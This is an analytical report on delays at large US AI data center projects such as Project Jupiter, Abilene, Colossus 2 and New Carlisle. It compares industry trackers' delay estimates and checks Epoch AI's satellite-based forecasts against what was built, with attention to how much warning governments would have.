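The dates mark different events, which made it easier for Oracle to say that nothing had changed. On September 24 Oracle said that the project "remains on our planned schedule". That could have been true even if Oracle had given up on early 2027, provided the schedule meant an opening in 2028. Later that day the press learned that Oracle had sent STACK's owner, Blue Owl, a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that covers events outside a company's control. A source told Reuters that Oracle cited possible delays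 in securing power (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, 2026).

The notice is weak evidence of how late the site will be. It lets Oracle keep paying a lower, development-stage rent for longer, so Oracle had a financial reason to send it even if a delay was only possible. It still shows that Oracle took the risk seriously enough to put it in writing, six months after the state postponed its permit decision and refused the pipeline route.

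SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and advertises the ones that came true, which is a reason to discount its confidence somewhat. Its account of the delay is well supported because it relies on dated public filings. The 2029 date is based on a judgment about how long the remaining disputes will last, and Oracle may find a way around them.

Oracle could bring in gas by truck, as it has done for more than a year at a data center in Salt Lake City. Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, reported in October that Oracle was considering this. A tanker of liquefied gas carries a little over 800,000 cubic feet, and the pipeline would deliver 400 million cubic feet a day, so replacing the pipeline entirely would take almost 500 loads a day. Supplying a single building would take about 120. Trucks could therefore let Oracle open part of the site early,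 which would be enough to make SemiAnalysis's forecast wrong.

Oracle would still need the air permit. The public hearing on it was first set for October 19 (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). Two weeks later the hearing was moved up to September 14 (Bowling, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*), and environmental lawyers complained about the rush. The New Mexico Supreme Court then froze the process in response to an environmental group's challenge. It lifted the stay on September 17 and rejected the challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The hearing then moved to December 7.

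In late October, neither the state's environment department nor the hearing officer would say officially whether the permit timetable was realistic, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). On November 5, Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the developers had joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing, the first time they had tried to slow the permit. Finished buildings on the site had no power.

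Satellite images alone would have been misleading at Project Jupiter. In October crews were working near the cooling equipment, usually a sign that a data center will open within months. But Gentin (2026) reported that month in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that work on the power plant had not started, because the developers were waiting for the air permit. In Mississippi, xAI ran dozens of turbines before it had a permit for them. An analyst needed images to count xAI's generators, and permit files to learn that Project Jupiter was still waiting for its air permit.

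### The dispute over two Texas sites

The Financial Times reported in spring 2026 that several large US data centers would miss their deadlines by more than three months. It relied on SynMax, which compares satellite images with permits, public statements and interviews. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax's images of Shackelford County from early April showed six cleared plots, with building work on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of 2026 but considered 2027 more realistic. In Milam County it also saw only one building under construction.

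The companies denied any delay. OpenAI said "our historic data center build-out is on schedule", and Oracle said each site it was developing for OpenAI was on time. SB Energy, the SoftBank company in charge of the Milam County site, said it was on pace to be one of the fastest of its kind. Construction executives told the newspaper that sites were short of electricians and pipe fitters.

Both sides agreed about how much had been built. Epoch AI's April 14 image of Shackelford County, taken after SynMax's, showed workers putting the roof on the first building. In Milam County, a March image showed steel framing and some roofing on one building, and regulatory filings gave October as its delivery date.

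Reports differed on what was due at the Shackelford County site in 2026. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the whole 1.4-gigawatt project. With only one of ten buildings under way, the site was far too late to meet that date. But the developer, Vantage, had promised only the first building by late 2026, which was still possible. Epoch AI's usual estimate of 150 days from roof to first operation would have a building roofed in mid-April operating by about mid-September.

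Delivery here also means that the developer hands the building over to the tenant, before the computers are running. If the ten buildings are the same size, each would hold about 0.2 of Shackelford County's 2 gigawatts. A government that took "on schedule" to mean 2 gigawatts in 2026 would have expected ten times too much.

The images also don't show whether the first building will have electricity. The Shackelford County site, like Project Jupiter, is to run on gas generators at the site, so the generators and their permits are as important as the roof.

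### Trouble in October 2026

By October the Financial Times was reporting that power and permit problems had delayed some Stargate sites, according to a Korean summary, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). It also reported that SB Energy was among companies that had postponed or shelved plans to go public. This matters for Milam County because SB Energy plans to fund and build the generators and storage that will supply most of the site's power. A satellite image cannot show a shortage of money until construction slows or stops.

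The newspaper partly blamed the trouble on AI companies' reliance on inexperienced builders. That does not fit Project Jupiter well, because Knuhtsen and colleagues class it as a well-funded project slowed by permits and local opposition. They say a project usually becomes credible once it has at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power, and permits. In November Project Jupiter's buildings were already standing, but it was barely credible by that test. It had its land and had ordered its fuel cells, but it had no gas supply or air permit.

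### How much notice the sites gave

The table allows the same 12 months for a government to decide and act. For Abilene, the warning window starts in the middle of the quarter when work began. For Project Jupiter, it starts on November 17, 2025, the date of the permit applications.

| Capacity | In use | Warning window (months) | Usable window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, 0.6 GW | By April 2026 | About 23 | About 11 |
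| Abilene, 1.2 GW | November 2026 (forecast) | About 30 | About 18 |
| Project Jupiter, Oracle's June date | By June 2027 | 19 | 7 |
| Project Jupiter, SemiAnalysis's date | 2029 | At least 37 | At least 25 |

Construction at Abilene gave far more warning than at either Memphis site. At Project Jupiter, the time available to act differs by a year and a half or more depending on the forecast, and a government that relied on the 2029 forecast would have much less time than it expected if Oracle's were right.

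A delay could also add compute, because chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimated that Project Jupiter would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents in late 2028. If the project slipped by a year and Oracle waited to buy newer chips, the same power would support about 6.2 million at the recent rate of improvement.

Project Jupiter already has finished buildings, as xAI did in Memphis, so its first computers could be running within months if Oracle gets its permit and its gas. A government that needs a year to respond would have to start preparing while the site still has no power.

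## How much of the capacity planned for 2026 is late

Several of OpenAI's Stargate sites are behind their original dates, but seven sites from one program can't show how common delays are. In spring 2026, a claim spread through the press that half of the US data center capacity due that year would be delayed or canceled. It grew out of an April 1 Bloomberg article that used figures from the research firm Sightline Climate. Two other firms that track the industry, SynMax and SemiAnalysis, reach different answers, mainly because they start from different lists of projects and define "late" differently.

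### Sightline Climate: 30 to 50% will miss the year

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) describes Sightline Climate's count of 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts, announced since 2024 and totaling 190 gigawatts. About 140 of them, with at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. In February, about 5 gigawatts of that were under construction and the other 11 had only been announced. Wang expected 30 to 50% of the 16 gigawatts not to open that year.

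That forecast predicts less delay than the inputs suggest. Wang gives 12 to 18 months as the usual time to build a data center, and only ten months of 2026 were left. If no project could start that late and still finish, 11 of the 16 gigawatts, or 69%, would slip. For no more than half to slip, everything under construction would have to finish, and at least 3 gigawatts with no visible work would have to be operating within ten months. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline Climate thought this possible only with "dramatic acceleration". The firm may also have missed some sites already under construction.

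The forecast draws on the record for 2025, when, according to Wang, 26% of expected capacity was delayed and another 10% of projects quietly moved their opening dates. Latitude Media (2026) and Axios both give the 26% as a share of 110 projects instead. The difference could matter because Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. If the delayed projects are also smaller than average, the share of projects delayed overstates the share of capacity delayed.

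Sightline Climate's forecast counts a project as late if it slips into the next calendar year. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) describes the late projects as delayed until at least 2027. A project due in January can therefore open in December and count as on time, while one due in late December counts as late if it slips by two weeks. Projects without a published date can't be counted as late, and Latitude Media reports that Amazon, Meta and Vantage don't share their timelines.

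In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same numbers, 777 projects with 16 gigawatts due and 5 gigawatts under construction, but credited them to a firm called Currence. A reader who saw both reports might have thought that a second count had confirmed the first.

### SynMax: half the list was late, but the total was nearly right

SynMax takes satellite images of US sites every week and compares progress with the dates companies give investors, or with dates from its partner Industrial Info Resources, which keeps a database of industrial projects. The April 2026 Financial Times report that questioned progress at two Texas Stargate sites used SynMax's data to estimate that almost 40% of US projects were at risk of falling behind, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The estimate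 uses a three-month threshold, so it leaves out shorter delays that Sightline Climate would count if they pushed a project into the next calendar year.

SynMax's estimates for 2026 changed a great deal within months. Nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 gigawatts, originally had stated opening dates that year. In January, *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* put the target at 22.6 gigawatts and forecast a shortfall of at least 4. By April, *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) listed only about 200 projects, totaling 10 gigawatts, as likely to open. In August, *Placing the Bust* found that only 10% of the capacity due in 2026 had no ground activity.

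Two-thirds of the original claims for 2026 had been dropped by April, but by August nine-tenths of the remaining capacity was visibly under way. Part of the reason is that when a developer moves an opening to 2027, the project leaves the 2026 list and no longer counts as late. A count made later in the year therefore tends to show less delay than one made earlier.

The way around this is to freeze the list and check it later, which SynMax did in SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*. On September 8, 2025, the Industrial Info Resources database held 168 projects with 11 gigawatts due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts of that arrived on time. But about 10 gigawatts came online altogether, because 5.3 gigawatts came from projects that joined the database after September. (The two parts add up to 10.8, so SynMax has presumably rounded the total down.)

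The list was nearly right about the total, even though it was wrong about half of its capacity. An official who needed only the national total would have got a fairly good estimate by believing the developers, and a far too low one by halving their claims. The list also left out the 5.3 gigawatts that arrived less than ten months later, which is too little warning for a government that needs a year. SynMax says its weekly images eventually picked up most of these projects, so better monitoring would have given somewhat more warning.

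This is the best test so far of announcements against results, though SynMax was evaluating its own product. It also tracks the end of construction, and the reported start dates used for comparison are usually precise only to the quarter.

### SemiAnalysis: the wrong denominator

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that the claim about half of 2026 capacity relies on the wrong data. They say Sightline Climate's database is weighted toward large, publicly announced projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed. They also think it misses much of the construction under way. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the US.

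SynMax estimates that the US added about 11 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, while Axios, using Sightline Climate's data, gives nearly 6 gigawatts for the whole world. Sightline Climate leaves out projects announced before 2024, which must include many of the data centers that opened in 2025.

SemiAnalysis cites the stability of its own forecast as further evidence. Over six months, its estimate of the capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its estimate for rented sites changed by less than 5%. The firm had scheduled speculative projects for 2028 or later from the start, so their cancellation did not affect the 2026 estimates.

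The forecast's stability doesn't show that it was accurate, and 2026 was not half over when SemiAnalysis published these figures. The small net changes could also hide larger overestimates and underestimates at individual sites. The firm cites as another success its forecast that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026. That forecast matched CoreWeave's own guidance, which is also a projection.

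| | Sightline Climate | SynMax | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Area | World | US | North America |
| Projects counted | Over 50 MW, announced since 2024 | Sites in an industry database, checked by satellite | Sites the firm judges credible |
| Meaning of "late" | Misses the calendar year | More than three months behind | Forecast revised |
| Result for 2026 | 30 to 50% of 16 GW | Nearly 40% of projects | About 1% (hyperscalers), under 5% (rented) |

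SynMax and SemiAnalysis also disagree about how much capacity will open in 2026. SynMax expected about 10 gigawatts, and it quotes SemiAnalysis as modeling 21 for the US. SynMax's figure looks low because, by its own check, about 10 gigawatts seem to have opened in the ten months to June 2026. The rest of the gap may come from what each firm counts as a data center, or as open.

All three firms sell their data. SynMax tells investors that delays will hurt technology companies' earnings, and SemiAnalysis tells them that its rivals' delay figures are worthless. The Federation of American Scientists does not sell such data. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of xAI's Memphis site and of a data center in the United Arab Emirates with what the companies had announced, and found that the two did not match, a conclusion both firms would accept.

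### What an announcement is worth

Announcing a data center costs developers almost nothing. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Data City, a planned 5-gigawatt campus that was to open its first 300 megawatts in 2026. Satellite images showed no work on the land, and the developer's website had little more than a contact button.

Errors in databases can also overstate delays. The developer Cloudburst plans a 1.2-gigawatt site in San Marcos, Texas. It promised 50 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026 and later moved that date to the fourth. Some public estimates list all 1.2 gigawatts for 2026, 24 times what the company promised. When the site missed its date, those estimates would show more than a gigawatt of delay, although only 50 megawatts were late.

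Texas has the largest volume of weak claims. In April 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large users to connect more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the grid's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Data centers accounted for over 87% of the requested capacity, or about 357 gigawatts, and SemiAnalysis regards 311 gigawatts of that as phantom demand.

Much of this comes from developers sensibly pursuing several sites at once, because they can't tell in advance which town will approve a site or which utility can supply it. They build where they first get approval and power, so one real data center can appear in several queues. A 2025 Texas law requires applicants to document their control of the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts to their power supply in emergencies. SemiAnalysis reports that speculative filings slowed afterward.

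Even after SemiAnalysis's deduction, about 46 gigawatts of data center requests remain, more than half of the Texas record. The queue is useless as a forecast for any one year, but an official could use it as a list of places to watch, because a large data center that wants grid power in Texas has to apply. One that generates all its own power may not have to, but Latitude Media reports that only 3% of the data centers due in 2026 planned to rely solely on on-site power.

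Visible work is much better evidence, as the check on the September 2025 list shows. SynMax uses each site's progress and the record of past builds to estimate its earliest possible and median finishing dates. Twelve projects on the list, totaling 2.2 gigawatts, had promised opening dates before SynMax's earliest estimate. All but one, a 30-megawatt site, missed those dates, by an average of 282 days. Of the 39 projects with promised dates between the earliest and median estimates, 31 missed, by an average of 106 days.

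An image can show with near certainty that a completion date is impossible. It is less useful for predicting the actual date, because the remaining work moves indoors and depends on equipment that an analyst can't see arriving.

### Nebius in New Jersey and Core Scientific in Texas

Two sites show how a delay develops after construction starts. The cloud company Nebius commissioned a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey from DataOne, a developer that had never built a data center in the US. DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months, using prefabricated parts. The dates come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, who compiled them from satellite images and the companies' statements.

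| Date | Promise or progress |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 25 MW promised by July, 50 MW by September, 100 MW by the end of the year |
| June 2025 | Delivery moved to August |
| September 2025 | DataOne calls the 50 MW building almost ready; images show cooling units for 25 MW |
| October 2025 | First 25 MW delivered |
| December 15, 2025 | Cooling units for the second 25 MW still going in |
| January or February 2026 | All 50 MW complete, by SemiAnalysis's estimate |

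The shell went up very quickly. Late deliveries from suppliers then delayed the project by about two months, and installing the power and cooling equipment took far longer than building the shell. The first 50 megawatts took 10 to 11 months instead of the planned 4, an overrun of at least 150%, which is more than twice the average overrun for nuclear plants. The build was still fast by the industry's standards. Despite the overrun, a government that spotted the site on the first day and needed 12 months to act would have been a month or two late.

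The second site is in Denton, Texas, where Core Scientific was preparing buildings for CoreWeave. In late 2024, the company planned to start handing over capacity at its CoreWeave sites by mid-2025. In its next results, it disclosed permit problems and a redesign linked to trouble with Nvidia's GB200 servers, and promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. That summer it blamed weather and construction for further delay. A satellite image from October 29 showed several buildings at Denton with no cooling units, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients that the company would miss the year-end date.

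The image confirmed the delay only two months before the deadline. Core Scientific's filings had indicated problems since early 2025, but they did not show how far behind the work was.

### How long a build takes once it starts

SynMax also used satellite images to measure how quickly US builders work. For 138 projects due online in 2025, totaling 9 gigawatts, it dated the clearing of the land, the first structure and the end of construction. The median build was five months shorter than in SynMax's earlier data, and the earliest finish it would expect also came five months sooner. Large campuses went up as quickly as smaller sites, which SynMax attributes to standard designs, prefabricated power equipment and temporary structures.

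The five-month figure may be unreliable. Its sample covers 82% of the capacity that the US added in 2025, so it must consist largely of finished projects and include few that stalled. Growth adds to this bias because, when developers start more projects every year, the slow ones from the latest and largest group are still under way, and quick builds make up an unusually large share of the projects that finish in a given year.

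SynMax excludes extreme cases from its median, including some that matter most for warning. In 2025 Meta put chips into large fabric tents before its permanent buildings were ready. At one site, where SynMax recorded the fastest completion in its sample, Meta cleared the land on April 27 and had the first structures up eight weeks later, on June 22. SynMax excluded Meta's tent projects as outliers. That is reasonable for an investor who wants a typical date, but a government that wants to know how soon capacity could arrive needs the outliers. As a group, Meta's 11 projects took longer than average.

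The measured times give a rough estimate of the warning window. According to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), half of the projects originally promised for the fourth quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, 16 to 18 months before the promised opening. A government that needed 12 months to decide and act would have had at least four months to spare on those projects. The other half would have left less time if they opened as promised. If construction times fell by another five months, the typical window would shrink to 11 to 13 months, which would use up nearly all of the margin.

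Land records could give more warning. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data center, so most of a long project may pass before construction starts. But buyers often use shell companies, and many of these purchases never lead to a data center.

### The counts since September 2026

Later forecasts cover 2027 and beyond, and they differ for the same reasons as the earlier ones. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60% of planned capacity to come online in the next two years. That is close to the result for SynMax's frozen list, but it is also a share of what developers have already planned. Capacity not yet announced may fill part of the gap, as it did in the year to June.

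Politics has become a larger source of doubt about data center plans since the midterm elections in November. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that the elections put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Morgan Stanley thinks about 5 gigawatts due in 2028 may open in 2029 instead (EconoTimes, 2026, *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*). Both estimates can be right, because Orennia counts everything that could be affected and Morgan Stanley counts what it expects to be delayed in one year. A government planning for new compute needs an estimate of expected delays, like Morgan Stanley's.

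Builders have not slowed down so far. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* called reports of delays and local bans real but "not the whole story". By SynMax's count, builders had cleared land for about 46 gigawatts of US capacity since the start of 2025.

In January SynMax saw no land clearing at 79% of the projects due in 2027. By August the figure was 39%, or about 14 gigawatts, although the two counts may not use the same units. SynMax argues that sites not cleared by late 2026 can't realistically open in 2027, because grid connections and large transformers take three to seven years.

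A project whose land hasn't been cleared can still open on time, because a developer can order transformers long before clearing the land, and one with its own turbines may not need the grid at all. xAI went from land clearing to a working cluster at Colossus 2 in less than eight months. According to SynMax's records, about half of the projects promised for late 2025 had not cleared their land 16 to 18 months ahead, but that doesn't mean they all opened late. Most of the 14 gigawatts will probably be late, but a government that removed all of it from its 2027 forecast would be assuming that every developer builds at an ordinary pace.

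## Epoch AI's satellite forecasts checked against what was built

SynMax and SemiAnalysis sell their forecasts, so outsiders can check only those the firms choose to release. Epoch AI publishes a free page for each site it follows, with a date and a reason for every step of construction. In November 2025 it also forecast milestones that six large US sites would reach during 2026. All six forecasts were too early. Four sites were one to four months late, a fifth is on course to be about 14 months late, and the sixth is complete but smaller than Epoch AI expected.

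### From a satellite image to a date

Epoch AI's analysts usually hear of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, then look for it in satellite images. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they once read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county in Google Earth, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and saw buildings on it that they recognized as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

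A data center looks a lot like a warehouse from above. To tell them apart, the analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. These signs vary by country, and in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors.

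The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images roughly every three days in clear weather. These are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and Epoch AI has only five or six high-resolution images of each of the largest sites.

To estimate when the computers start, the analysts add their usual 150 days to the date of a finished roof.

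A satellite image shows what had been built by the date it was taken, but not when it was built. If a roof is complete in a picture from May 10, workers may have finished it weeks earlier. Epoch AI warns that a site may already be well past one gigawatt when the evidence first shows it has reached that level.

It is harder to judge whether the computers are running, and the analysts can conclude too early that they are. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI put Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts, counting two buildings that had looked finished from above since March but were not yet running. On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, and the next day Epoch AI cut its figure to 0.3 gigawatts. It now dates the start of those two buildings to May 23.

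### From cooling units to computing power

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates the size of the computer. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and width of its fans. If a site has n units that can each remove q megawatts of heat, then

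$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n\,q}{k}, \qquad P_{\text{total}} = r\,P_{\text{IT}}$$

where k allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, and r is the ratio of total facility power to IT power. Epoch AI sets r at 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence.

If the number of chips N is known, the analysts can skip the cooling. They multiply N by the server power per chip, s, and add 14% for other computing equipment. To get H100-equivalents, they multiply N by the chip's peak 8-bit speed, f, and divide by the speed of one H100:

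$$P_{\text{IT}} = 1.14\,N s, \qquad \text{H100e} = \frac{N f}{1.979\times10^{15}}$$

The power capacity of the first cluster at Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, can be estimated from both a satellite image and a company filing. The image, from September 8, 2025, showed 121 chillers, which Epoch AI thought could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. SpaceX later disclosed in a stock market filing that the cluster had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts of compute power. Epoch AI takes that to mean server power, which implies 210 × 1.14 = 239 megawatts of IT power and, at a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4, 335 megawatts for the whole facility. Each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cluster has the computing power of 278,000 H100s.

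An analyst who had only the September image and guessed the right chip would have estimated about 92,000 chips, or 232,000 H100-equivalents, from 200 megawatts. That is about a sixth too low, although xAI may have added chillers before the cluster opened in October.

Epoch AI says 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The best check on this is at a Google site in Omaha, where its model estimated the cooling capacity of seven towers at 210.5 megawatts and a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. In other cases, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But Epoch AI tuned the model on those reference values, so the close fit is weaker evidence of how accurate it would be on a new site.

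Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The one building now running there has 369 megawatts of IT power.

### Six forecasts from November 2025

In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of total facility power during 2026, and a sixth, Fairwater Wisconsin, to open its first phase. Its site pages now give IT power instead. The table converts IT power to facility power with Epoch AI's default ratios, except at Abilene, where Epoch AI separately estimates 103 megawatts of IT power and 147 megawatts of facility power per building. Errors are the differences between the forecast and actual calendar months.

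| Site and milestone | Forecast | Best current estimate | IT power then (MW) | Total facility power then (MW) | Error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | April 2026 | 369 | 443 | 1 late |
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | 910 | 1,092 | 2 late |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW | February 2026 | June 2026 | 946 | 1,324 | 4 late |
| Abilene, 1 GW | July 2026 | November 2026 (unconfirmed) | 824 | 1,176 | 4 late |
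| Meta Prometheus, 1 GW | May 2026 | July 2027 (forecast) | 868 | 1,042 | 14 late |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, borderline 1 GW | March 2026 | Not on current plans | 636 | 763 | Never |

These are mostly Epoch AI's own estimates, so it is in effect grading its own forecasts. Companies have confirmed some of them. Microsoft (2026) said it began start-up work at the Wisconsin site in April and announced on June 23 that the site was fully operational. The forecast dates were therefore one month too early for start-up and three months too early for full operation. Microsoft called the building "ahead of schedule", so Epoch AI had forecast an earlier date than the company had planned.

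Five buildings at the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, still had unfinished generators on February 9, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI judged that the buildings were running by March 23, which would mean they started between those dates.

The power estimate is a bigger source of doubt than the image dates. If the true power at New Carlisle were 10% below the estimate, which is well inside the stated margin of error, the site would have passed one gigawatt in October instead of March. If it were 40% above the estimate, at the edge of that margin, the site would have passed one gigawatt by December 2025, before the forecast date.

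Colossus 2 crossed between images from April 6 and June 15, so it was two to four months late.

Of the four sites that seem to have reached their milestones, Abilene has the least certain date. On September 10 Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, which comes to about 880 megawatts of facility power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two opened on November 1. On March 24, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would open seven months later, as Building 3 was thought to have done. But Epoch AI now thinks Building 3 started operating in late May, after eight months, which moves Building 8's opening to about November 18.

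The least accurate of the dated forecasts is for Meta Prometheus, a site of tents and ordinary buildings spread across an Ohio business park. It had 471 megawatts of IT power by the end of August, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts it at 676 megawatts from November 30. At the higher ratio of 1.4, which may suit a site that includes rented buildings, it would reach one gigawatt in January 2027, eight months later than forecast.

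Epoch AI's forecast for Fayetteville, Georgia, got the site's size wrong. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists the site as complete since June 2026, and even at a ratio of 1.4 the site would have only 890 megawatts. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether they are for Microsoft.

Epoch AI's errors were large compared with how far ahead it was forecasting. New Carlisle took four months instead of the two forecast in November 2025, Colossus 2 took seven instead of three, and Abilene took 12 instead of eight. These delays would have given a government extra time, but one that needs 12 months to act would still have been too late for most of these milestones.

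Two other forecasts were made far enough ahead to be useful. One put the first phase of Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, in January 2028, and Epoch AI still gave that date in June 2026. The other, made 22 months ahead, had the whole Wisconsin campus running by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives May 2028, which is 30 months after the forecast was made. That is 36% longer than forecast, close to the 34% average Ansar reported for late data centers, though one site can't confirm his figure.

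The forecast of computing power was more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By the end of November, Epoch AI ranked it first, with 1.475 million.

A site's power capacity is a poor proxy for its compute. New Carlisle has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Abilene has 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do about a third less computation than Abilene's chips for the same power. A government that based its rules on power would therefore rank New Carlisle above Abilene, even though Abilene has more compute.

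### Why the forecasts were too early

The allowance of 150 days from roof to operation seems too short for recent buildings. Epoch AI's site pages give both dates for several buildings without using the 150-day allowance to work out the operation date.

| Building | Roof seen complete | Estimated start of operation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Building 16 | September 26, 2025 | March 23, 2026 | 178 |
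| New Carlisle, Building 11 | May 10, 2025 | December 23, 2025 | 227 |
| Prometheus, Building 5 | June 1, 2025 | January 18, 2026 | 231 |
| Abilene, Building 4 | September 26, 2025 | May 23, 2026 | 239 |

The average gap is about seven months. Both dates in each row may be somewhat late because they mostly come from images, so the true gaps could be longer or shorter. Still, all four exceed 150 days, and a forecast that relied on the 150-day rule would have been one to three months early at these buildings. Epoch AI has started to adjust, adding four months to the usual five for the latest pair of buildings at New Carlisle.

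Power supply explains the much longer delay at Prometheus. Meta put up its tents quickly and then had to wait for gas plants. One northern tent had a roof by October 2025 and was due to start about 13 months later.

Satellites are bad at detecting the wait between a building's completion and its use. Several tents in the southern group looked structurally complete in May 2026. On August 31, a drone with an infrared camera showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents (67%). At the gas plant next door, turbines with 139 of the plant's 200 megawatts of capacity (69%) were running, so the two measurements support each other. Few governments could fly a drone over a rival country's data center to make the same check.

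### From first work to one gigawatt

"Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less" (Epoch AI, November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt for the sites it covered. None of the sites had reached a gigawatt by then, so the range depended on forecasts, including xAI's projection of 12 months. The newer dates raise both ends of the range, to 16 months for the fastest site and 63 months for the slowest.

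| Site | Land clearing begins | Months to first operation | Months to 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 | 29 (unconfirmed) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 | 58 (forecast) |
| Meta Prometheus | April 2022 | 41 | 63 (forecast) |

The three fastest sites took 1.3 to 2.4 years. A government that noticed construction as soon as it began and needed 12 months to act would have had about four months left at Colossus 2, 13 at New Carlisle and 17 at Abilene, assuming it could tell from bare ground how large each site would become.

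The two longest times are weak evidence of how quickly a builder could work. At Prometheus, Meta began clearing land for the first buildings in 2022 but didn't start on the northern part of the site until about June 2025. The first northern tents should take about 18 months from then. Microsoft redesigned the later part of the Wisconsin campus partway through construction.

Satellite images can reveal a project months before its announcement. In Wisconsin, land clearing began ten months before Microsoft announced the project in May 2024.

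Trackers also disagree about which site reached a gigawatt first. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest campuses by the newsletter Data Center Richness, notes that Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first and SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The newsletter describes Epoch AI's threshold as a gigawatt of IT power, but it is a gigawatt of total facility power. New Carlisle did not reach a gigawatt of IT power until October 2026, seven months after it met Epoch AI's threshold.

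### Whether larger sites take longer to build

Edelman and Ho predicted in September 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute would add about a year to the lead time, which would slow growth. The largest site's record gives some evidence on both points.

Growth has not slowed so far. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. The doubling time is still seven months when measured from 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. In September, Campos and Cottier of Epoch AI found that the record for IT power was doubling more slowly, every ten months. At these rates, computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and IT power 2.3-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

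Edelman and Ho measured scale by cost, and power is the better guide to cost because Epoch AI assumes the same cost per watt for every chip. Judged by power, the largest site now costs about seven times as much as the largest site in mid-2024. If the prediction holds, a record-setting site should now take about ten months longer to build than one did then.

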